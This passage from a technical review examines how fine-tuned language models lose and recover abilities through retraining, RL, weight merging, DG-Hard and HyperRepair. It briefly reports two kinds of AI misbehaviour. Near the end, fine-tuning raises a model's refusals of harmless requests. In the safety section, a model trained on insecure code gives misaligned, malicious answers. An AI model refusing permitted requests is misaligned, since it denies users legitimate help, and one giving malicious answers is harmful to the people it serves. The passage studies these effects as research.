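Every model got much worse after learning to count and then improved during the pathology training. Pathology questions do not seem to improve general ability by themselves. When Zhu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA-OneVision on them alone, its general score fell by 0.9 points, to 75.5. The model that had first lost almost 14 points from learning to count ended up only 1.6 points below that score.

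This comparison does not rule out all new learning, because the pathology questions could have taught a damaged model something the undamaged one already knew, such as that it should answer in words. Zhu and colleagues think something like this happened. In their view, training on counting had biased the model towards answering with numbers but had not erased its understanding of images.

In one test, researchers had models caption 100 ordinary images and measured how much probability the models gave to number words and digits. Models with a stronger tendency towards numbers had lower general scores (rank correlation −0.84). After being trained on counting, one model responded to a picture of a bed by stating the number of pillows. When it was then trained on pathology, it described the bed again, and its tendency towards numbers fell.

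The correlation could have another cause, but a further experiment supports the explanation. Each layer of these models has a block that detects features and then writes the results into the stream of information that determines the output. Zhu and colleagues trained only these blocks, first in full and then with the writing part frozen. Freezing that part reduced the general loss after all five tasks from 15.7 points to 2.1, and the models still learned the new tasks almost as well.

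The bird test gives the strongest evidence that knowledge survived. Qwen2.5-VL originally identified 81.4% of the birds correctly, and bird training raised this to 93.5%. The score fell to 0.2% after counting training, then rose to 12.1% after the pathology training and 92.6% after the model learned to read text in images. Learning to read text does not teach a model to tell bird species apart, and the final score was well above the original one, so the model must have kept most of what it had learned from the bird training.

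That collapse was largely a format problem. After counting training, the same model scored 0.1% on the multiple-choice test AI2D, far below chance. The training also lowered the model's counting score from 58.6% to 50.6%, so the run is a poor example of successful fine-tuning. It used four times the main learning rate for LLaVA-OneVision.

LLaVA-OneVision did learn to count, but it lost part of that skill as its general score recovered. Its counting score had risen from 52.4% to 73.0%, then fell to 64.6% during the pathology training, a loss of about two fifths of the gain. The recovery did not last, as training on clocks brought the general score back down to 65.5. In this sequence, the general score depended heavily on which narrow task the model had learned most recently.

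### Reinforcement learning after SFT

Many developers use SFT and then RL, and often find that RL makes a model better at problems unlike those in its training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, argue that much of this improvement comes from recovering an ability the model lost during SFT.

Their main task was a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. In training, a jack, queen or king counted as 10. To test whether the model had learned arithmetic and not just this rule, they changed the values to 11, 12 and 13. An 11-billion-parameter Llama did best under the changed rule at checkpoint 140 of supervised fine-tuning. After that, it got steadily worse under the changed rule while still improving under the original one.

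Jin and colleagues started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. In Llama, RL restored some of the lost ability if it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but performance hardly ever exceeded its early peak. They conclude that RL can't restore the lost ability after too much SFT. They think this is because RL learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, so it works poorly when the model gets almost everything right or wrong. They estimate that the model needs to succeed on about 40% to 80% of the training problems.

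Their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only partly support this. RL raised the score under the changed rule by 1.3 to 5.6 points when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, but lowered it when it started from any of the five between 1,200 and 1,600. The test had only 234 problems, so any one of these changes could be due to chance, but the consistent pattern is unlikely to be. The best score after RL was 19.7%, the same as the best score before it.

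However, the late checkpoints had not lost more of the ability. Before RL, the Qwen model scored 17.5% and 18.0% under the changed rule at checkpoints 1,200 and 1,300, higher than at any of the eight checkpoints that RL improved. RL then reduced those scores to 12.0% and 8.6%. The proposed explanation does not fit these results either, because at these two checkpoints the model solved about 61% of the problems under the original rule, well within the recommended range. At checkpoints 400 to 700 it solved only 32% to 35%, and RL still helped. Long SFT made this form of RL harmful, but the experiment does not show that SFT had erased the skill or that another kind of training would have failed.

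Jin and colleagues also tried a more realistic sequence, in which Qwen2.5 models learned from worked reasoning and then practised mathematics with RL. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they tested several checkpoints on instruction following, general knowledge, safety and truthfulness. These are the averages of the four scores:

| SFT checkpoint | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 58.2 | not tested |
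| 200 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| 600 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| 1,400 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| 1,800 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| 2,400 | 48.5 | 46.5 |

RL again helped most when it started from checkpoints in the middle of the range, and it did harm when it started from those at the end. It did not bring the model close to its original score from any checkpoint, even the earliest. Stopping SFT sooner would have prevented much more of the loss than RL repaired.

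The 7-billion-parameter model seemed to recover much better. Its average on six tests fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and returned to 54.6 after RL. Yet its instruction-following score, which had dropped from 61.4 to 52.1, rose only to 52.3. More than half the improvement in the average came from two knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, on which the model ended above its original level. The MMLU-Pro scores also move in steps of about 1.4 points, as they would on a test with only 70 questions. The average makes the recovery look more complete than it was, because gains on the knowledge tests offset the loss in instruction following.

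RL does not seem to teach these abilities by itself. When Jin and colleagues trained the original 7-billion-parameter model with RL alone for 400 steps, its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 33.9 to 15.2, and its safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5. They used a different RL method in that run, so it is only a rough control.

### Reversible and lasting losses

Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), looked for the point at which SFT begins to cause lasting damage. They trained Llama 2 models on instruction data for ten passes, then briefly trained the model from each pass on ordinary web text like that in its pretraining. Each of these recovery runs used about 40,000 passages, with roughly as many tokens as one pass of the instruction data. They chose passages that the Llama model already predicted well, so that the text would restore earlier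 behavior without adding much new knowledge.

After this treatment, models from every stage predicted web text about as well as the original. On two knowledge tests, MMLU and a set of science questions called ARC, models from the early passes matched or beat the original, while models from the late passes improved but stayed clearly below it. Zhang and colleagues call the early, reversible stage "pseudo forgetting" and the later one "actual forgetting".

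This result is better evidence of a lasting loss than the failure of RL at late checkpoints, because the same treatment worked on one measure but not the other. The effect was small, though, with all MMLU scores between about 41% and 47%. Ten passes is also a lot of training, and Thede and colleagues found large changes in behaviour after just one.

Training the original model on the same web passages would show whether the early models outperform it because of the extra text. Every model got the same amount of web text, although the late models had drifted further, so training the late models for several passes would show whether they only needed more. Until someone tries this longer training, "actual forgetting" means a loss that one short round of training did not reverse, which is a weaker claim than that the ability was erased.

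The treatment was a diagnostic test and would probably be a poor repair. It works by readapting the model to plain web text, which is likely to weaken the instruction following it gained from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### The loss and return of safe behaviour

Developers usually add safety training late, and other companies then fine-tune the finished model. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), Ung and colleagues found that models forgot more of their safety training when ordinary tasks followed it than they forgot of those tasks when safety training came last. Models also forgot more safety information about some groups of people than about others. A model's average safety score could therefore return to normal while it still handled questions about one group badly.

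A good deal of safe behaviour can return with little or no safety data. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, SFT on reasoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 74.5 to 70.1, and RL on mathematics raised it to 72.9. But when RL started from the smaller model's last checkpoint, that model's safety score fell further, from 61.8 to 58.0, so developers can't rely on RL to restore safety as a side effect.

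OpenAI researchers obtained a much more complete recovery in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 30 steps (120 examples), the model no longer gave misaligned answers in their tests.

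The 120 examples of secure code did not cover the unrelated subjects in those tests, so they could hardly have taught the model good behaviour there from scratch. The model had very probably kept its earlier behaviour and needed only a little training to return to it.

OpenAI's case was easier than most, though, because the narrow training had taught the model nothing worth keeping. A company whose model loses safe behaviour while being adapted to medicine wants to restore that behaviour without losing what the model learned about medicine. A score of zero on a fixed set of questions also does not rule out bad answers to other questions.

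### The cost of each repair

The table compares repairs with scores from before the damage, after the damage and after the repair. Losses are relative to the original model, in percent for the first row and in points for the others.

| Study and model | Repair data | Loss before repair | Loss after repair | Share regained | New skill, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thede and colleagues, Llama | 126,000 preference pairs, 40% from the new field | 13.5 | 1.7 | 87% | Legal gain rose from 9.6% to 18.9% (8B model) |
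| Thinking Machines, Qwen3-8B | General prompts, with the original model as teacher | 6 | 2 | 67% | Company knowledge rose from 36 to 41 |
| Zhu and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision | Pathology questions | 13.7 | 2.5 | 82% | Counting fell from 73.0 to 64.6 |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics problems | 4.2 | 0.6 | 85% | Mathematics rose from 62.5 to 62.9 |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics problems | 4.4 | 2.8 | 36% | Mathematics fell from 51.0 to 50.8 |

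The amount of data does not reliably predict how complete a recovery will be. OpenAI needed 120 examples to reverse a broad change in behaviour, while 126,000 pairs did not fully restore Llama's handling of long conversations. What the model had lost probably mattered more. The quickest and most complete recoveries involved a general tendency, such as answering with numbers or giving malicious advice, which one small change can correct everywhere. When a skill has many separate parts, a short round of training has to correct much more.

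The share regained also depends on which ability a study reports. The 87% for Llama is for instruction following, one of its better recoveries. The 85% for Qwen2.5-7B is an average across abilities, and its instruction following hardly recovered.

Whether the new skill survived depended partly on whether the repair continued to train it. The DPO data included legal examples, and the RL stage trained on mathematics, the main subject of the SFT before it. The pathology questions did not train LLaVA-OneVision to count, and it lost part of that skill. Thinking Machines' model was the exception and kept its company knowledge without further training on the documents. Its repair trained it on its own answers to general prompts, which may have left that knowledge largely intact, but the repair also had only a small loss to reverse.

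## Repair by merging models or editing weights

A company that has kept the original weights can use them to repair a fine-tuned model without old data or further training, most simply by averaging the two models weight by weight:

merged weights = a × (original) + (1 − a) × (fine-tuned)

With a at 1 the result is the original model, and with a at 0 it is the fine-tuned one. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made, the formula is the same as

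merged weights = original + (1 − a) × ΔW

so merging shrinks every part of the change by the same factor. As in Palit and colleagues' removal test, the original weights can supply abilities that the fine-tuned model had lost, so the practical question is how much of the new skill survives the repair.

### Why averaging can work

The two-weight example shows how averaging can be a good bargain. The model solved task A at (1, 0), and training on B moved it to (0.64, −0.48). Halfway between them, at (0.82, −0.24), the error on A is 0.18, down from 0.36 after fine-tuning, and the error on B is 0.3, down from 0.6 before it. The loss depends on the square of the error, so halving an error removes three quarters of the loss. The average therefore repairs 75% of the damage to A and keeps 75% of the improvement on B. When both losses curve in this way,

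share of damage repaired = 1 − (1 − a)²

share of improvement kept = 1 − a²

Merging with *a* = 0.2 would repair 36% of the damage and lose 4% of the improvement. But no value of *a* reaches (1, −0.75), the weights that solve both tasks, because that point is not on the line between the two models.

These formulas also assume that the loss stays low along the line. Fine-tuning begins at the original weights, so a short run usually leaves both models in the same low-loss region. If they are in different regions, their average can be worse than either model. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), returns zero for every input.

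Early results with averaging were encouraging. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) introduced WiSE-FT, which averages image models with their fine-tuned versions to keep them robust on unfamiliar kinds of images. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Yong Lin, Hangyu Lin and colleagues (2024) applied averaging to the alignment tax that OpenAI had found in InstructGPT, merging language models from before and after reinforcement learning on human preferences. They reported that this gave the best trade-off between alignment and earlier abilities of all the methods they tested.

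### Task vectors and TIES

Researchers also call ΔW a task vector, a term from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2023). They add the task vectors of several models to the original weights to combine skills, or subtract one to weaken a behaviour. Adding a fraction of a single task vector to the original weights is the same as taking a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights.

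Task vectors from different models can conflict, because one model may have raised a weight that another lowered. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav and colleagues, 2023) deals with such conflicts in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, often the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. Choose a direction for each weight by adding up the remaining changes and taking the sign of the total.
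3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign, and add the result to the original weights.

The table works through an example with two models and four weights, keeping the larger half of each model's changes.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in model 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Change in model 2 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Model 1, trimmed | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
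| Model 2, trimmed | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Chosen sign | + | − | none | + |
| TIES result | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Plain average | 0.25 | −0.275 | 0.1 | 0.375 |

TIES keeps each model's large changes at full strength, while plain averaging weakens them. A related method, DARE, drops changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten.

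Both methods were designed to combine several fine-tuned models. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) points out that a developer repairing a single model has no conflicting signs to resolve and nothing to average, so only the trimming step of TIES has any effect.

### Later tests of merging

Harmon and colleagues merged each of three 7-billion-parameter models from their survey with the checkpoint its developers had started from. They used both straight-line averaging and spherical averaging, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, adjusted for lucky guesses.

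| Category | Original | Code model | Line, a = 0.2 | Line, a = 0.8 | Arc, a = 0.2 | Arc, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.5 | 51.9 | 43.7 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Language | 45.1 | 43.2 | 39.1 | 37.4 | 32.1 | 30.7 |
| "Knowledge" | 58.4 | 56.4 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 53.4 | 44.1 |
| Liberal arts | 74.2 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 58.7 |

Both parent models answered about 52% of the logic questions correctly, but no merged model answered more than 44% correctly. A trade-off between old and new abilities cannot explain this, because neither parent was weak at logic. The liberal arts scores held up much better, except in one of the arc merges. Harmon and colleagues had base models reason in writing on the logic tests, but not on the liberal arts tests. Merging may therefore have damaged the models' ability to work through a problem in text more than their stored knowledge.

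Merging OpenThinker3 with its starting checkpoint failed more obviously. The merged model often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Only OpenThinker, an earlier model in the same series, improved slightly after merging, and it still got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

Thede and colleagues found a smoother trade-off. They fine-tuned three medium-sized models on legal data, then merged each with its original, using TIES and keeping the largest 10% of the changes. The more weight they gave the fine-tuned model, the better the merged model did on legal tasks and the more it forgot. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they also tried plain averaging, DARE, and a combination of DARE and TIES. Every method recovered old abilities but lowered legal performance. The same was true when they merged models trained with DPO. Applying DPO after merging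 recovered some of the legal performance but did not remove the trade-off.

Thede and colleagues conclude that merging cannot separate adaptation from forgetting. That is a fair summary of their curves, but the choice of merging method did change how steep and how curved the trade-off was. This matters in practice because many developers would accept losing 4% of a new skill to repair a third of the damage. Two of the three models also had little new skill to lose, since fine-tuning had improved LegalBench scores by only 1.2% for Qwen and 1.5% for Gemma, compared with 9.6% for Llama.

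### Why the results differ

Harmon and colleagues suggest that their checkpoints may have been further apart than those in earlier merging studies. They did not measure the distance, but two of their results fit this explanation. Some merged models did worse than both parents, as happens when an average falls outside the low-loss region. Merging along a line and along an arc also gave very different results, although the two paths nearly coincide when the two sets of weights are close together. At a = 0.2, the line merge answered 43.7% of the logic questions correctly and the arc merge 24.6%.

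They also point out that they merged only two models, while other researchers often merge eight or more. Merging more models helps when each task vector consists of a useful part shared by all the models and a random part of its own. Averaging eight such vectors keeps the shared part and shrinks the random part to about 35% of its size (1/√8). Averaging one fine-tuned model with its original shrinks both parts equally. To benefit from merging more models, a company would have to fine-tune its model several times, and any damage common to all the runs would remain.

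The kind of loss probably matters as well. Abro and Tahir report a case in which plain averaging almost completely avoided the trade-off. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on four-option medical exam questions, which raised its medical score from 63.1% to 75.3% but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%. An equal average of the original and fine-tuned models scored 75.4% in medicine and 85.9% on GSM8K.

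A model that has practised choosing among four options may stop working through sums, even if it still can. If that caused the collapse, halving the weight change might have been enough to restore the habit, while the medical skill was strong enough to survive the halving. Many of Thede and colleagues' measures, such as answer length, can instead change gradually, so half the weight change might leave much of the shift in place.

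Abro and Tahir's wider results also favoured averaging. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on seven tasks each, then gave all 14 resulting models nine tests of other abilities. Thirteen of the 14 lost three points or more on at least one test. Equal averaging repaired 76% of this damage and kept 97.5% of the fine-tuned models' scores on the new tasks. The fine-tuning runs were short and used a low learning rate, so the models being averaged probably had similar weights.

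### Removing the small pieces of the weight change

In these experiments, fine-tuning had raised 55 of the 126 other scores and lowered 30, but averaging erased 44% of the gains. Abro and Tahir's own method, DG-Hard, is meant to keep more of them by removing only the part of the weight change that looks like noise.

Their theory is that a weight change contains a strong, simple signal that serves the new task and a large amount of random drift. The drift builds up because training proceeds in small batches, each of which moves the weights in slightly different directions, and nothing in the training removes it. To separate the two, they use singular value decomposition, the method that Palit and colleagues used to split a weight change into pieces of different sizes. For each weight matrix, DG-Hard works as follows:

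1. Subtract the original matrix from the fine-tuned one to get ΔW.
2. Split ΔW into its pieces and find the median size.
3. Calculate a cutoff from the median. For a square matrix, it is 2.858 times the median.
4. Keep every piece larger than the cutoff at full strength and remove the others.
5. Add the remaining pieces back to the original matrix.

The cutoff comes from a property of random matrices. If an n × n matrix contains only independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, the size of its largest piece is about 2σ√n. Anything clearly larger is probably signal. Gavish and Donoho calculated in 2014 that the cutoff with the smallest expected error is slightly higher, at (4/√3)σ√n, or about 2.31σ√n. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with random changes of about 0.0001, the size of the largest random piece would be about 0.0128 and the cutoff would be 0.0148. σ is unknown, but if most of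 the pieces are noise, the median piece is too, so its size can be used to get a good estimate of σ.

In one matrix from the Llama model, only 30 of 3,072 pieces were above the cutoff. Repairing a whole model took at most three minutes on one graphics processor and required no data.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to. The scores are percentages, and "size" is the size of the weight change relative to full fine-tuning.

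| Version | Size | Winogrande (new task) | GSM8K | ARC (science) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 63.9 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 50.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 89.7 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 87.3 |
| Equal average | 0.50 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 60.9 |
| TIES, matched size | 0.50 | 68.0 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 47.3 |
| DG-Hard, matched size | 0.50 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 75.3 | 87.1 |
| DG-Hard, standard cutoff | 0.31 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 73.9 | 85.0 |

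With the same amount of total change remaining, DG-Hard kept almost all of the new skill, while TIES lost most of it. This shows that it matters which changes are kept, as well as how much of the total change remains. Averaging did better than DG-Hard on the science test where the score had dropped, but lost most of the gain on HellaSwag.

Over all 14 models, the two methods repaired similar amounts of damage:

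| Measure | DG-Hard | Equal average |
|---|---|---|
| Damage repaired | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Unchanged scores that stayed within 3 points of the original | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| Gains on other tests kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| New-task score kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |

The difference between DG-Hard and averaging in damage repaired is within the margin of error. DG-Hard keeps more of the gains on tests outside the new task, but those gains may partly come from learning the test format. The Qwen model trained on pronoun puzzles gained 37 points on HellaSwag, probably because it had learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected way, not because the puzzles had taught it that much about everyday situations. DG-Hard's advantage also depended on the model. On a score that balances other abilities against the new task, DG-Hard did better than averaging on six of the seven Qwen models and tied on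 the other. Averaging did better on four of the seven Llama models, worse on one and tied on two.

The 97.3% is a share of the whole score on the new task, so it can understate how much of the improvement from fine-tuning was lost. On ReClor, a logic test, fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 48.6% to 68.0%, and DG-Hard then reduced it to 60.4%. The repaired model kept 89% of the fine-tuned score but only 61% of the improvement.

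DG-Hard also restored some safe behaviour, though Abro and Tahir used no safety data. After Winogrande training, Llama refused 75.5% of harmful requests, down from 88.0%, and DG-Hard raised this to 84.0%. Training the Qwen model on another task had increased its refusals of harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%, and DG-Hard reduced them to 4.0%. However, DG-Hard also lowered the medical Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 99.5% to 91.5%, below the original model's 95.0%.

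These results show that the edit can be useful, but they are weaker evidence that noise caused the damage. Averaging, which shrinks signal and noise equally, repaired about as much. In the Winogrande example, the DG-Hard version that kept more of the weight change also scored slightly higher on GSM8K, ARC and HellaSwag. If the additional pieces were only harmful noise, keeping them should have lowered those scores.

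Palit and colleagues restored lost facts by removing only the largest piece of each weight change. This is nearly the opposite of DG-Hard, which would have kept that piece. The two methods may therefore suit different kinds of damage. Testing both on the same models would help developers choose between them.

### A side network that responds to the prompt

Merging and DG-Hard both produce a single set of weights for every prompt, so any change that helps an old ability can also weaken the new skill. *HyperRepair* (2026) avoids this by leaving the fine-tuned weights alone and attaching a small side network. The side network reads the model's internal states and calculates a correction to the last one before the model chooses each token:

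corrected state = fine-tuned state + λ(x) × correction

The gate, λ(x), is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x. Training pushes it towards 1 for general prompts and towards 0 for prompts from the specialised field. When it is 0, the model behaves exactly as it did before the repair.

Training a side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so a further network, called a hypernetwork, learns to generate them. The procedure has four steps:

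1. Fine-tune copies of one base model on different tasks, and train a side network to repair each copy.
2. Give each copy and the base model the same 150 general prompts, and record how their internal states differ at each layer. The average differences form the copy's "fingerprint".
3. Train the hypernetwork to produce a suitable side network from a fingerprint.
4. Take the fingerprint of a new fine-tuned model and generate its side network in a single pass.

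The last step takes less than a minute and needs no examples from the new model's field. The side network adds about 0.13% to the model's parameters, but it has to run for every token the model generates.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 tasks. The hypernetwork learned from nine of these tasks and then repaired models trained on the other three: classifying contract clauses, recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant, and answering questions that require reasoning about a passage. The general score is the average of 15 tests.

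| Models | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, average of three | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama, average of three | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| All six | 60.2 | 49.6 | 56.2 |

Fine-tuning had lowered the models' general score to 82.5% of the original, and the repair raised it to 93.4%. This recovered 6.6 of the 10.6 lost points, or 62%. The repaired models also kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' specialised score.

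The gate contributed to this result. When the researchers kept the correction fully on for every prompt, the Qwen models' general score rose further, but their specialised score fell. The test may have been easy for the gate, since a request to classify a contract clause differs greatly from a mathematics problem. A prompt that combines the two, such as a lawyer's request to read a clause and calculate the interest due under it, could be harder because the gate sets one value for the whole prompt.

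It is less clear that the side network restores old knowledge, because it was trained on labelled examples from the same 15 tests that measure recovery, though other programming exercises replaced HumanEval's. Some of the improvement must be new learning, because the repaired model can outscore the original. Training on reading passages had lowered the Qwen model's general score only from 63.3 to 63.1, but the side network raised it to 66.7. On ARC, the repaired model scored 70.4%, compared with 51.4% for the original.

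New learning of this kind can hide remaining losses on other tests when scores are averaged. If each score is capped at the original model's score on that test, the repair raises the six models' average from 49.2 to 54.3. The original model averaged 60.2, so the repair closed 46% of the gap.

Most of the improvement also did not depend on what each model had lost. When the researchers gave every Qwen model the same side network instead of using fingerprints, the general score was only 2.24 points lower. The shared network therefore accounted for roughly five of the seven points the Qwen models gained.

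The mathematics results are better evidence of restored access. The Qwen model trained on voice-assistant requests scored zero on MATH, a set of competition problems, before the repair and 35.8% after it, close to the original 39.3%. Its side network had 9.6 million parameters. At the 2 to 4 bits per parameter that Marek and colleagues cite for language models, it could store at most about 5 megabytes, very little room for the arithmetic, algebra and language needed to solve such problems. The fine-tuned model had probably kept most of the skill, and the side network helped it use that skill again.

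Programming ability recovered much less. The same model's score on MBPP, a set of short coding tasks, had fallen from 63.8% to zero, and the repair raised it only to 23.2%. The contract model's score fell from 63.8% to 28.8% and recovered to 41.8%. A simpler method called FAPM, which returns selected weights to their original values, raised the contract model's score to 44.0% without a side network.

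To help distinguish restored knowledge from new learning, researchers could also attach a side network to the undamaged base model and train it on the same examples. If the base model improved as much as the damaged ones, the gains would come mainly from learning the test tasks. A larger improvement in the damaged models would be evidence that the side network had restored lost knowledge.
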